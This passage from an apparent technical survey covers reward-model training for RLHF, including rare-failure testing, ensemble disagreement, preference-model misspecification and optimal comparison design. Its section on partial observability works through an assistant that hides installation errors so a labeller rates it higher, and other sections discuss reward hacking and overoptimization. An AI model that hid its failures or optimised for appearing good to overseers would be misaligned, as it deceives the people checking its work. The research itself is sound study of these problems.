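If a model fails on one request in a million, the probability of seeing no failures in a million requests is e⁻¹, or about 37%. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, that probability has to fall to 5%, which takes n = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about three million samples with no failures.

Even this figure assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half, it doubles to six million. Each new version of the model needs a new test, and the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

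Finding a rare failure is easier than training against it with comparisons, because someone has to compare the failure with a better answer. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about combining two particular medicines, and the model answers one in 100 of these dangerously, so the overall rate is again one in a million. A random sample the size of HH-RLHF would contain about 17 such requests. With two answers to each, there is a 71% chance that no pair contains a dangerous answer. For a sample the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, the chance is 92%.

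The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on a set of comparisons, would not reveal the gap. A model that scored every comparison of this sort wrongly would lose a few ten-thousandths of a percentage point in accuracy, while an accuracy of 70% measured on 10,000 comparisons has a random error of about half a percentage point.

Random sampling is the wrong method here, because a tester who knows that the danger lies in questions about these medicines can ask only those. The failure rate among them is one in 100, and 299 clean samples are enough to rule out a higher one. This reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10,000, but a tester who suspects the wrong medicines will get 299 clean samples and learn nothing about the failures.

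Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies for HH-RLHF, which was a loose form of targeted sampling. They had no guidelines on what counted as harm, and their requests range from violent crime to alphabet soup, all with equal weight. Other datasets have little or no coverage of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues removed tasks with potentially unsafe requests or answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, which makes sense for a dataset about helpfulness. RLHFlow includes only the helpful part of HH-RLHF, and its one component devoted to safety supplies about 3% of the comparisons.

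### Equal accuracy, different choices

If feedback data leave a region of behaviour open, reward models trained on the same data can differ there while performing equally well elsewhere. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed this. Few later studies have matched the scale of its experiments, although its models, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, are small by today's standards.

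They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and which part of the training text the model reads. For each task, they then turned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogues from HH-RLHF, and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles. They used human comparisons for the first two tasks and labels on single examples for the third.

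The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries and 69.2% for helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of 16 answers to the same request. Models with different pretraining seeds ranked the same answer first only 39–45% of the time, depending on size and task. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed 55–70% of the time, and random picks would agree 6% of the time.

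Picking different answers matters little if both are good, but the scores suggest that some of the disagreement did matter. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score rose by 2.2 points when scored by the model that chose the summary, but by only 1.7 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the model that chose the summary. Larger reward models did not narrow this gap.

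The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries went on. Their rankings of the policy's new outputs became less correlated, especially when the penalty for diverging from the reference policy was small. One would expect this if the policy moves towards answers that the comparisons do not cover, because the reward models extrapolate differently there.

### What ensembles repaired

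One response is to combine several reward models, so that one model's mistake counts for less. But the free constant for each request can give each model's scores a different zero point, which makes their median meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked best. When such an ensemble chose among 64 summaries of a Reddit post, its choice beat the starting model's summary 90.0% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single reward model.

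The ensemble helped more in reinforcement learning. For helpfulness with the smallest reward models, cutting the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 when a single model supplied the reward. With the ensemble of models from different pretraining seeds, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

But some failures survived because all the members shared them. Eisenstein and colleagues document five. When they trained for helpfulness, the share of answers in the form of a list rose from about 8% in the comparison data to roughly 50%, although lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. Training for factual consistency made the news summaries short, and they lost most of their figures. (A summary that states very little is rarely wrong.)

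Coste, Anwar and colleagues were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They reported that combining five reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest score, practically eliminated overoptimization when a policy picks the best of up to 12,500 answers. With reinforcement learning, this also required a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In their simulation, however, a larger reward model supplied all the labels in place of humans. That model may share quirks with the five smaller ones that real people would not, in which case the simulation would miss the errors that all five have in common. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own work, where a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models detected less of the damage than a general language model that had never seen those comparisons.

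Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit into a formula. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than two. Searching harder makes the remaining error more costly. Under their assumptions, the amount by which the ensemble can be expected to overrate the winning answer is at most 2.4 standard deviations of its error for 16 candidates and 5.3 for a million, apart from any constant offset.

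### Finding an open region

If two reward models fit a dataset's comparisons equally well but rank two new answers differently, the comparisons alone did not determine that ranking. A developer can check for such disagreements without collecting new labels. The check is more sensitive when the models were pretrained differently, because models that share a pretraining seed extrapolate in the same way.

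Agreement among reward models is much weaker evidence that the data determines the behaviour. In the regression where both inputs were always equal, a hundred least-squares programs with the same penalty would all return the same wrong coefficients. Reward models share an architecture, a training method and much of their pretraining text, and these similarities can lead them all to the same guess.

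Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates lists by one point. The scores, and the differences between models, are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better and the models had rated them correctly. Only information from outside the scores can distinguish the two cases.

The eigenvalue check from the previous section measures how much the training comparisons varied in the relevant direction, so it does not depend on agreement. The method of Movva and colleagues allows a rougher check by describing a dataset's features in words. If none of the features concerns, say, whether an agent asks for permission, the dataset probably cannot teach a model whether to ask. Both checks can miss qualities that the underlying representation does not capture.

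Held-out domains provide the outside information. For instance, a developer could leave all medical conversations out of training, then test the reward model on comparisons from that domain. If accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, the other domains did not determine what people want from medical answers. Good accuracy is encouraging, but only for the domain tested. The test also requires labels from that domain, so developers cannot run it on tasks whose results people cannot judge or on requests that nobody has thought of.

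The labels used for checking contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single measure of quality is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the models. They recommend using two measures whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge. Errors that appear under both measures are likely to be the models' own. An exact test often exists for program code, but both measures would have to come from people for the religious and secular answers to a grieving user.

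## When labels do not follow the intended behaviour

The gaps described so far come from missing comparisons, and better-chosen comparisons could close many of them if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If people choose in some other way, the model class may contain no reward function that produces the preferences in the data. The consistent set is then empty, but training still returns a reward function, usually without warning.

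### The best fit depends on the questions

Suppose the temperature rise of the immersion heater in Ljung's overview equals the square of the voltage, y = x², and an engineer fits the straight line y = θx. Measurements at 1 and 2 volts give θ = 1.8, and measurements at 3 and 4 volts give θ = 3.64. Each is the best slope for the voltages used, and repeating the measurements at those voltages would not change it.

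A classical result in statistics covers the general case. As data accumulate, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the θ that minimises

average over queries q of KL(P(· | q), P_θ(· | q))

where P gives the true choice probabilities, P_θ gives the model's, and KL is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty. If some θ gives the true probabilities, the divergence is zero for every query, so it makes no difference how often each query appears. If none does, a better fit on one query costs a worse fit on another, and the most frequent queries count most.

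For example, suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, 30% rank B over C over A, and 10% rank C over B over A, and they always label according to their ranking. Then 60% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited labels gives the following scores, with C fixed at zero.

| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share preferring A to B |
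|---|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | 2.60 | 2.20 | 60% |
| BC and AC | 0.41 | 2.20 | 14% |
| All three, equally often | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% |

The model ranks A first when its data compare A with B and B with C. It ranks B first when the data compare B with C and A with C, although 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. In both cases the model exactly reproduces the rates in its own data, so it would look perfect on held-out comparisons of the same pairs. The error shows up only on the missing pair, as when the model fitted to the first dataset predicts that 93% of people prefer A to C.

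When every answer has its own score and the compared answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues explain. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another random draw. In the example, A comes first if C makes up less than a quarter of the draws and B comes first if C makes up more, so the order of A and B depends on how often the sampled model writes C.

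Paraphrases can have the same effect. If the candidates are two versions of A, two of B and one of C, the versions of A rank first. Adding a second version of C puts the versions of B first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone then has to decide which answers count as similar.

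Data cleaning can also affect how answers are ranked. Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this amounts to a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, A comes first in the example because it wins both of its contests.

Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one answer above a second that every annotator prefers. All comparisons share a single set of weights, and the weights that fit the comparisons best overall can get the unanimous pair wrong.

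### People who differ in ways the data omit

In the example, the labels would make sense if the data showed which group each labeller belonged to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they received.

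One example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who cannot afford college without the grant.

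Anonymous choices between two answers cannot show whether the one most people prefer is also better on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by one point and 40% prefer answer B by ten points. B's average reward is then 3.4 points higher. If the 40% prefer B by only one point, A's average reward is 0.2 points higher. In both cases, 60% of the labels favour A if everyone picks the answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank answers correctly by average reward from such data, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

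A person's rate of labelling errors shows how strong that person's preference is, but pooling labels mixes the error rates of different people, so the pooled labels do not show how strong their preferences are. For example, if 68% of people prefer A by one point, 32% prefer B by five, and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the labels split about 50:50, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

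If personal differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, the usual fit ranks answers by their average reward. But in other cases the fit can misrank answers even when the majority prefers the one with the higher average reward in every pair. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the 60% care so much about A that its average reward is by far the highest. The majority prefers A to B, but the fit still puts B first when all pairs are compared equally often.

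Labellers can also exploit the rule. If just over a sixth of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score drops below A's, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting is known to create this incentive to misreport.

Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each answer, to flag answers on which hidden context seems to matter. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are requests written to trick a model into harmful replies. One version of the new method reduced this to 13% by using a score near the bottom of each answer's estimated distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

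That caution works well when the disagreement is between helpfulness and safety. But it would also penalise the religious answer to a grieving user just because people disagree about it. The impossibility theorem also applies to this method. The method infers the spread of scores by assuming that the two answers' scores vary independently, even though the same person judges both.

### Recovering the average, and what this assumes

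*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a case in which the usual fit does not account for how strongly people prefer an option. In the example, 70% of people prefer option 1 by one point, and 30% prefer the alternative by M points. The usual fit selects option 1 however large M is. If M is 100, people are on average 29.3 points worse off with option 1 than with the alternative.

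They also derive a formula for the bias when rewards are linear in features and the differences in those features follow a normal distribution. The fit converges to a weighted average of people's preferences, up to scale. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first answer in a pair. People with stronger preferences therefore get less weight. Someone who chooses at 50:50 has a weight of 0.25, while someone who is 99% sure has a weight of about 0.01.

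The sign estimator changes only the training loss. It picks the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most labels, ignoring the size of the gaps between rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every group that likes an answer more than average, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. In the ABC example with only BC and AC compared, the method would correctly leave the order of A and B open.

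But the assumption of symmetry excludes the cases that cause most concern, where a majority with a mild preference opposes a minority with a strong one. With M = 100, about 51% of the labels still favour option 1, so the sign estimator chooses it too. Its error also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard estimate.

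Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. With 200,000 labels, the method reduced the angle between the estimated preference direction and the true average to 41°, from 63° with the usual fit. Disagreement with the average person's choices fell from about 12% to 8%. It is encouraging that the method did better even though the simulated population was not symmetric. But both the labels and the true average came from a language model, and real people may differ from one another in other ways.

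Collecting more from each labeller addresses the problem more directly. An even split of labels between two answers could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the people strongly prefer each answer. If the same people judge the same pair twice, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong views almost never do. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given a linear reward model and some mild conditions. The apparent fault in the model of people was therefore also a fault in the kind of data collected.

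Nash learning from human feedback gives up the single score and instead trains a policy to do as well as possible against any other policy in direct comparisons. For the ABC population it would always give A, and if majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) it chooses among the three at random. Halpern and colleagues also report how much average welfare each method can lose, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward gaps multiplied by a large number η. In the worst case, the best policy achieves at least about η times the welfare of the usual method's choice. For Nash learning the factor is about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller one.

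### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller may also have clear preferences but be mistaken about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The labeller sees only the log, and an empty log could mean either that the assistant never tried to install the software or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error.

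Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −8. An attempt that leaves errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth −1. If the labeller assigns probability p to an empty log hiding a failure, and 1 − p to nothing having been done, the log looks worth −8p and the strategy of hiding errors looks worth 3 − 4p on average. This exceeds the 0.5 for leaving errors visible whenever p is below 62.5%, so the feedback favours hiding errors, and more labels would only make that result more certain.

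Lang and colleagues prove that, in such settings, training optimises how good the behaviour looks to the labeller. Suppose the resulting policy isn't truly optimal, and compare it with an optimal policy that the feedback would reject. The trained policy then either makes labellers overestimate its results more, or sacrifices real value so that they underestimate it less. An example of the latter is an assistant that fills the log with details nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. (A later section asks whether a model trained in this way comes to aim at pleasing the labeller.)

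One remedy is to include the labeller's beliefs in the model, so that the learner treats each label as a judgement of what the labeller thinks happened. In simulations of four such cases, the usual method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

The correction can expose an existing ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so the labels determine only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the labeller's beliefs. One reward function compatible with the labels gives a huge reward for success with hidden errors, and a policy trained on it would hide errors. More generally, Lang and colleagues show that a change to the total rewards of runs cannot be detected from the labels if some reward function could produce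 it and its average under the labeller's beliefs is the same for every possible observation. Where no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the model of the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward.

However, people do not hold beliefs about every detail of a long run of AI behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models beliefs about a limited number of features. It mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Labellers watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A learner that accounted for this mistake could treat the reward as evidence that people like grasping.

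They prove that feedback determines the value of every possible run if each run's true features are a weighted sum of feature lists that labellers believe they have seen. This is again a rank condition, but on beliefs instead of inputs. For example, if labellers never suspect that an error has been hidden, their feedback contains no information about how bad hiding errors is.

The theorem requires the labellers' beliefs to be known. Lang and Forré suggest estimating them from the internal representations of a large AI model. These representations need not match human concepts exactly, as long as a linear translation exists that also fits people's beliefs. They have not tested this proposal.

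### Can behaviour reveal both preferences and mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that, without further assumptions, people's biases and beliefs cannot be learned from the same data as their preferences.

We can describe a person with two unknowns: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose a labeller always picks the longer answer. Perhaps the labeller values length, or values accuracy and mistakes length for a sign of it. In principle, the labeller could even value brevity and choose wrongly every time.

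Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not determine their reward function, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either, although it does reduce the ambiguity when the agent being observed is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without further assumptions, an agent acting on its guess about the person's reward cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

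When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
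| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into any of these planner-reward pairs. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it with a few more lines, so no explanation can be much shorter than the description of the behaviour. The absurd pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so the hypothesis that a person pursues −R and systematically fails is about as simple as the hypothesis that they competently pursue R.

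Finally, the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and people disagree about both across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. A preference for simpler explanations therefore favours the wrong ones over the right one.

This is the weakest step. Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative, and they concede that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. But the argument about reversal doesn't depend on this step, because even if the reasonable explanation were very short, its reversed version would be nearly as short in any ordinary language.

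Armstrong relates the problem to system identification in a blog post, *Learning human preferences*. Black-box knowledge of an agent covers its inputs and outputs, and white-box knowledge also covers its algorithm. What he calls structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences, and which select actions. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and engineers choose among them by simplicity or by how well they suit the purpose. But one can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the algorithm, and simplicity does not favour the original labels.

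A commenter on the post objects that preferences may be something observers use to interpret the algorithm, rather than part of the algorithm itself. Armstrong agrees, but replies that an observer's definition of preferences would still be needed. Another commenter thinks that preferences make descriptions shorter. For example, when hockey teams switch sides for the second period, anyone who knows what each team wants can immediately predict how their play will change.

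This is a good reason to expect a compact model of a person to contain something like goals. The theorem still holds, because the absurd explanations can use the same compact model to describe the behaviour. But if the model does contain something like goals, it may be possible to identify them once someone supplies the labels. Armstrong thinks it is an open empirical question whether a few assumptions would be enough to separate beliefs, preferences and biases, or whether they are too entangled.

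Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. The post suggests some assumptions that a learner could use, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger.

Assuming only that people comparing two answers choose the better one more than half the time rules out the explanations in which their preferences are reversed or they have none. All the identifiability results in earlier sections rest on an assumption of this kind, usually a stronger one such as Bradley–Terry. The assumption fails where most people share a bias. A labeller who mistakes length for accuracy may usually choose the worse answer when the longer one is less accurate, and the data alone do not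 show which comparisons those are. Developers would have to check some answers independently, for instance by having experts verify the facts.

### Is there always a preference to find?

In the cases so far, each labeller had a definite preference, even if the data hid or distorted it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often do not reflect a real preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question again a few months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

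In other cases, people form a preference while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when the same treatment is described as having a "10% mortality rate". Unlimited labels would then converge to an average of people's answers across the wordings they happened to see, so the result would depend on how the questions were worded, even if one person gave every label.

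Ghafouri and colleagues examined two feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that annotators' inconsistency pushes results in particular directions rather than just adding random noise that averages out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

These effects are large, but they do not show that the filtered verdicts are better. Inconsistent annotators may also hold different values from the others, in which case removing them excludes that group's views. Nor does consistency guarantee that a label measures the right thing. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both would answer repeated questions consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably real and stable in many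 ordinary tasks, such as choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. The problem is worst for contested questions about values.

People may also hold stable preferences that don't rank every pair of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who finds two options incomparable but has to choose one. The person may choose at random and so pick differently on different days. A learner that assumes complete preferences would mistake this for irrationality. In their model, that mistake gives a machine less reason to defer to the person.

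An even split between A and B could also mean that the two are equally good rather than incomparable. To check, one can improve A slightly and ask again. If A and B were equal, the improved version A⁺ should win more often than B. If they are incomparable, the split may stay at 50:50, even if 90% of people prefer A⁺ to A. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these three rates, so the fitted scores again depend on which pairs are used. Comparing A⁺ with A and A with B puts A⁺ 2.2 points above B, while comparing A with B and A⁺ with B gives all three the same score.

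Benavoli and colleagues conclude that learners must drop the assumption that preferences are complete. Letting labellers mark two answers as incomparable would at least record that they are. The labels would still not determine what the model should do in such cases, so developers would have to decide.

### Changing the labellers instead of the model

If people do not choose as the preference model assumes, researchers can also try to change how they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tested this with a delivery game much like the one Knox and colleagues had used earlier. The researchers tried to make people judge clips either by summed reward or by regret.

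They tried three methods. Some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on screen while choosing. Others learned beforehand how to calculate it. For a third group, the only change was that the interface replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | Participants per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
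|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slight shift, not significant |

The learned reward functions usually improved too, leading to near-optimal policies more often. However, when people were trained to use summed reward in the same game, their labels fitted the model better but the learned rewards did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed reward. A closer match between labellers and model thus removes misspecification, but not the ambiguities that the model has even with perfect labels.

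Rewording a question can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a version of the game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge clips by expected outcomes, including luck. Instead, it significantly shifted their choices towards regret, which ignores luck.

These small experiments used tasks with known rewards. Showing people the correct quantity is impossible when nobody knows the reward function, so training people and rewording the question are more practical. Both seem most useful when people have a stable preference and the only doubt is how they express it. For a contested moral question, an interface that makes answers more consistent may create the preference it records. The labels would then fit the preference model better, but the better fit would no longer be evidence that the model describes what people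 want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate datasets with differently worded questions and analysing each with its own model of how people choose. In cases like the earlier gamble, each of the two kinds of label would provide information that the other lacks.

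## Choosing comparisons by optimal experiment design

Even when people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, paying them to compare answers costs far more than generating the answers with a language model. A developer can therefore generate many more pairs than people could judge, and send only some of them to labellers. Optimal experiment design means choosing the comparisons that maximise a stated measure of information for a given budget. To apply it, the developer first has to know how much a single comparison reveals.

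### The information in one comparison

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that z is the difference between the two answers' features. The first answer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z))

Let y be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. The logarithm of the label's probability is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and a small change in θ changes it at the rate

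(y − p) z

If this rate tends to be far from zero, nearby values of θ explain the label noticeably better or worse, so the label helps to tell them apart. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which is the average of the rate times its own transpose. Only y is random here, and the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p). The information in one comparison is therefore

p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The matrix zzᵀ shows which direction of θ the comparison gives information about, and p(1 − p) is the weight on that information. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an evenly matched pair has about 25 times the weight of the lopsided one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about how good either player is.

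An evenly matched pair is informative only if the answers differ in their features. Two identical answers split the labels 50:50, but their z is zero, so the labels carry no information. The table shows the trade-off between an even match and a large z for a single feature whose true weight is 1, where the lead in points equals z and the information is z²p(1 − p).

| Lead of the better answer | Chance that it wins | Information about the weight |
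|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

In the best pair here, one answer leads the other by about 2.4 points. With several features, two answers can differ a lot and still be evenly matched, such as when one is much more accurate and the other much easier to read. Such pairs are valuable because they show how people trade one quality against another.

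### Dividing 10,000 comparisons

The information matrices of separate comparisons add, and with many labels the diagonal of the inverse of their sum gives the variances of the estimated weights. Suppose there are two features, 10,000 comparisons to label, and rewards so close to zero that p is about 0.5 for every pair. The feature difference is (1, 1) in 99% of the pairs, as when the more accurate answer is also longer, and (1, −1) in the other 1%.

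Both vectors have a squared length of 2. Along the unit vector in the direction of (1, 1), the total information is 9,900 × ¼ × 2 = 4,950, and the standard error is 1/√4,950, or about 0.014. In the direction of (1, −1), the information is 100 × ¼ × 2 = 50, and the standard error is 0.14. An equal split gives information of 2,500 and a standard error of 0.02 in each direction. The developer would need 500,000 comparisons in total to reach a standard error of 0.02 in the direction of (1, −1) without changing the mixture.

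Whether the equal split is better depends on what the developer wants. It makes the estimate for (1, −1) seven times as precise and the estimate for (1, 1) somewhat less precise. Statisticians have several criteria for such choices:

- D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights.
- A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the weights.
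- G-optimality minimises the largest variance among the predictions for all candidate pairs.

In the example, the equal split is best by all three criteria. Its determinant is 25 times that of the 99:1 mixture, and its sum of variances is 1/25 as large.

A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 connects D- and G-optimality. Let M be the average of zzᵀ over the chosen comparisons, and suppose that all labels carry equal weight. The prediction for a pair with difference z then has a variance proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z. According to the theorem, a design that maximises the determinant of M also minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z, and with d features this minimum is d. The equal split gives both pairs the value 2, as the theorem requires, while the 99:1 mixture gives the rare pair the value 100.

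This lets developers check a design, because any value above d, the number of features, means that a better design exists. Even with the best design, n evenly matched comparisons leave a largest variance of at least 4d/n. For a reward that is linear in GPT-3's 12,288 features, 100,000 perfectly allocated comparisons would still leave at least one predicted gap with a standard error of 0.7 points.

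*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions in which a person ranks several answers. It proves that there is an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, however many are available. It also describes a pool in which only one question gives information about a certain feature. Random sampling asks that question no more often than any other, so the estimate for that feature gets worse as the pool grows. The 99:1 mixture has the same problem.

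### The best design depends on the answer

In ordinary linear regression, the best design depends only on the available inputs. For comparisons, it also depends on θ, because p depends on θ, and the developer is running the experiment to find θ.

Suppose the developer can choose between a pair of responses with difference (1, 1) and a second pair with difference (½, ½). If the weights are near zero, the responses in each pair are almost evenly matched, and the first pair gives four times as much information as the second. If both weights are 2.3, the higher-scoring response in the first pair leads by 4.6 points and wins 99% of the time, while the one in the second pair leads by 2.3 points. The second pair then gives about twice as much information as the first.

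One solution is to leave the weight p(1 − p) out of the calculation, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. A developer can then fix the whole design before collecting any labels, which suits companies that send comparisons to annotators in large batches. Another solution is to work in rounds, estimating the probabilities from the labels collected so far.

Shen and colleagues tested the second approach. They used the output of the reward model's last hidden layer as the features and chose each batch of comparisons by D-optimality, with p taken from the current reward model. They compared eight selection rules, including this one, on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, using answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also counts earlier comparisons ranked new answers best and gave the most stable results. Batches of 125 worked better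 than batches of 1,000 because each choice relied on more recent estimates. However, the labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people.

In most cases, learning was faster under all the rules when the simulated annotator could also compare answers to different requests. These comparisons would also determine the free constant for each request. A reward model can easily score a poem against a computer program, but it is less clear that a person can compare them meaningfully.

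### Weighting precision by what the policy needs

D-optimality treats all directions of θ alike. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) instead ask which comparisons would most improve the final policy. In their setting, a developer generates a large pool of answers from the reference policy, picks the pairs to label before seeing any feedback, and then trains with DPO.

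Their argument has two steps. An error in the parameters lowers the RLHF objective by an amount roughly proportional to

(θ − θ*)ᵀ I(θ*) (θ − θ*)

where θ* stands for the parameters of the best policy. When the policy's scores are linear in features, I(θ*) measures how much those features vary among the answers that the best policy gives to the same request. If its answers hardly vary in some direction, an error in that direction does little harm.

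The second step concerns the size of the errors. With n comparisons, their variances are of the order of Σ†/n, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the design, up to a scale factor. The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and leaves the rest at zero. Combining the two steps gives an expected loss of the order of

tr(I(θ*) Σ†) / n

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Han and colleagues propose choosing the design that minimises this trace.

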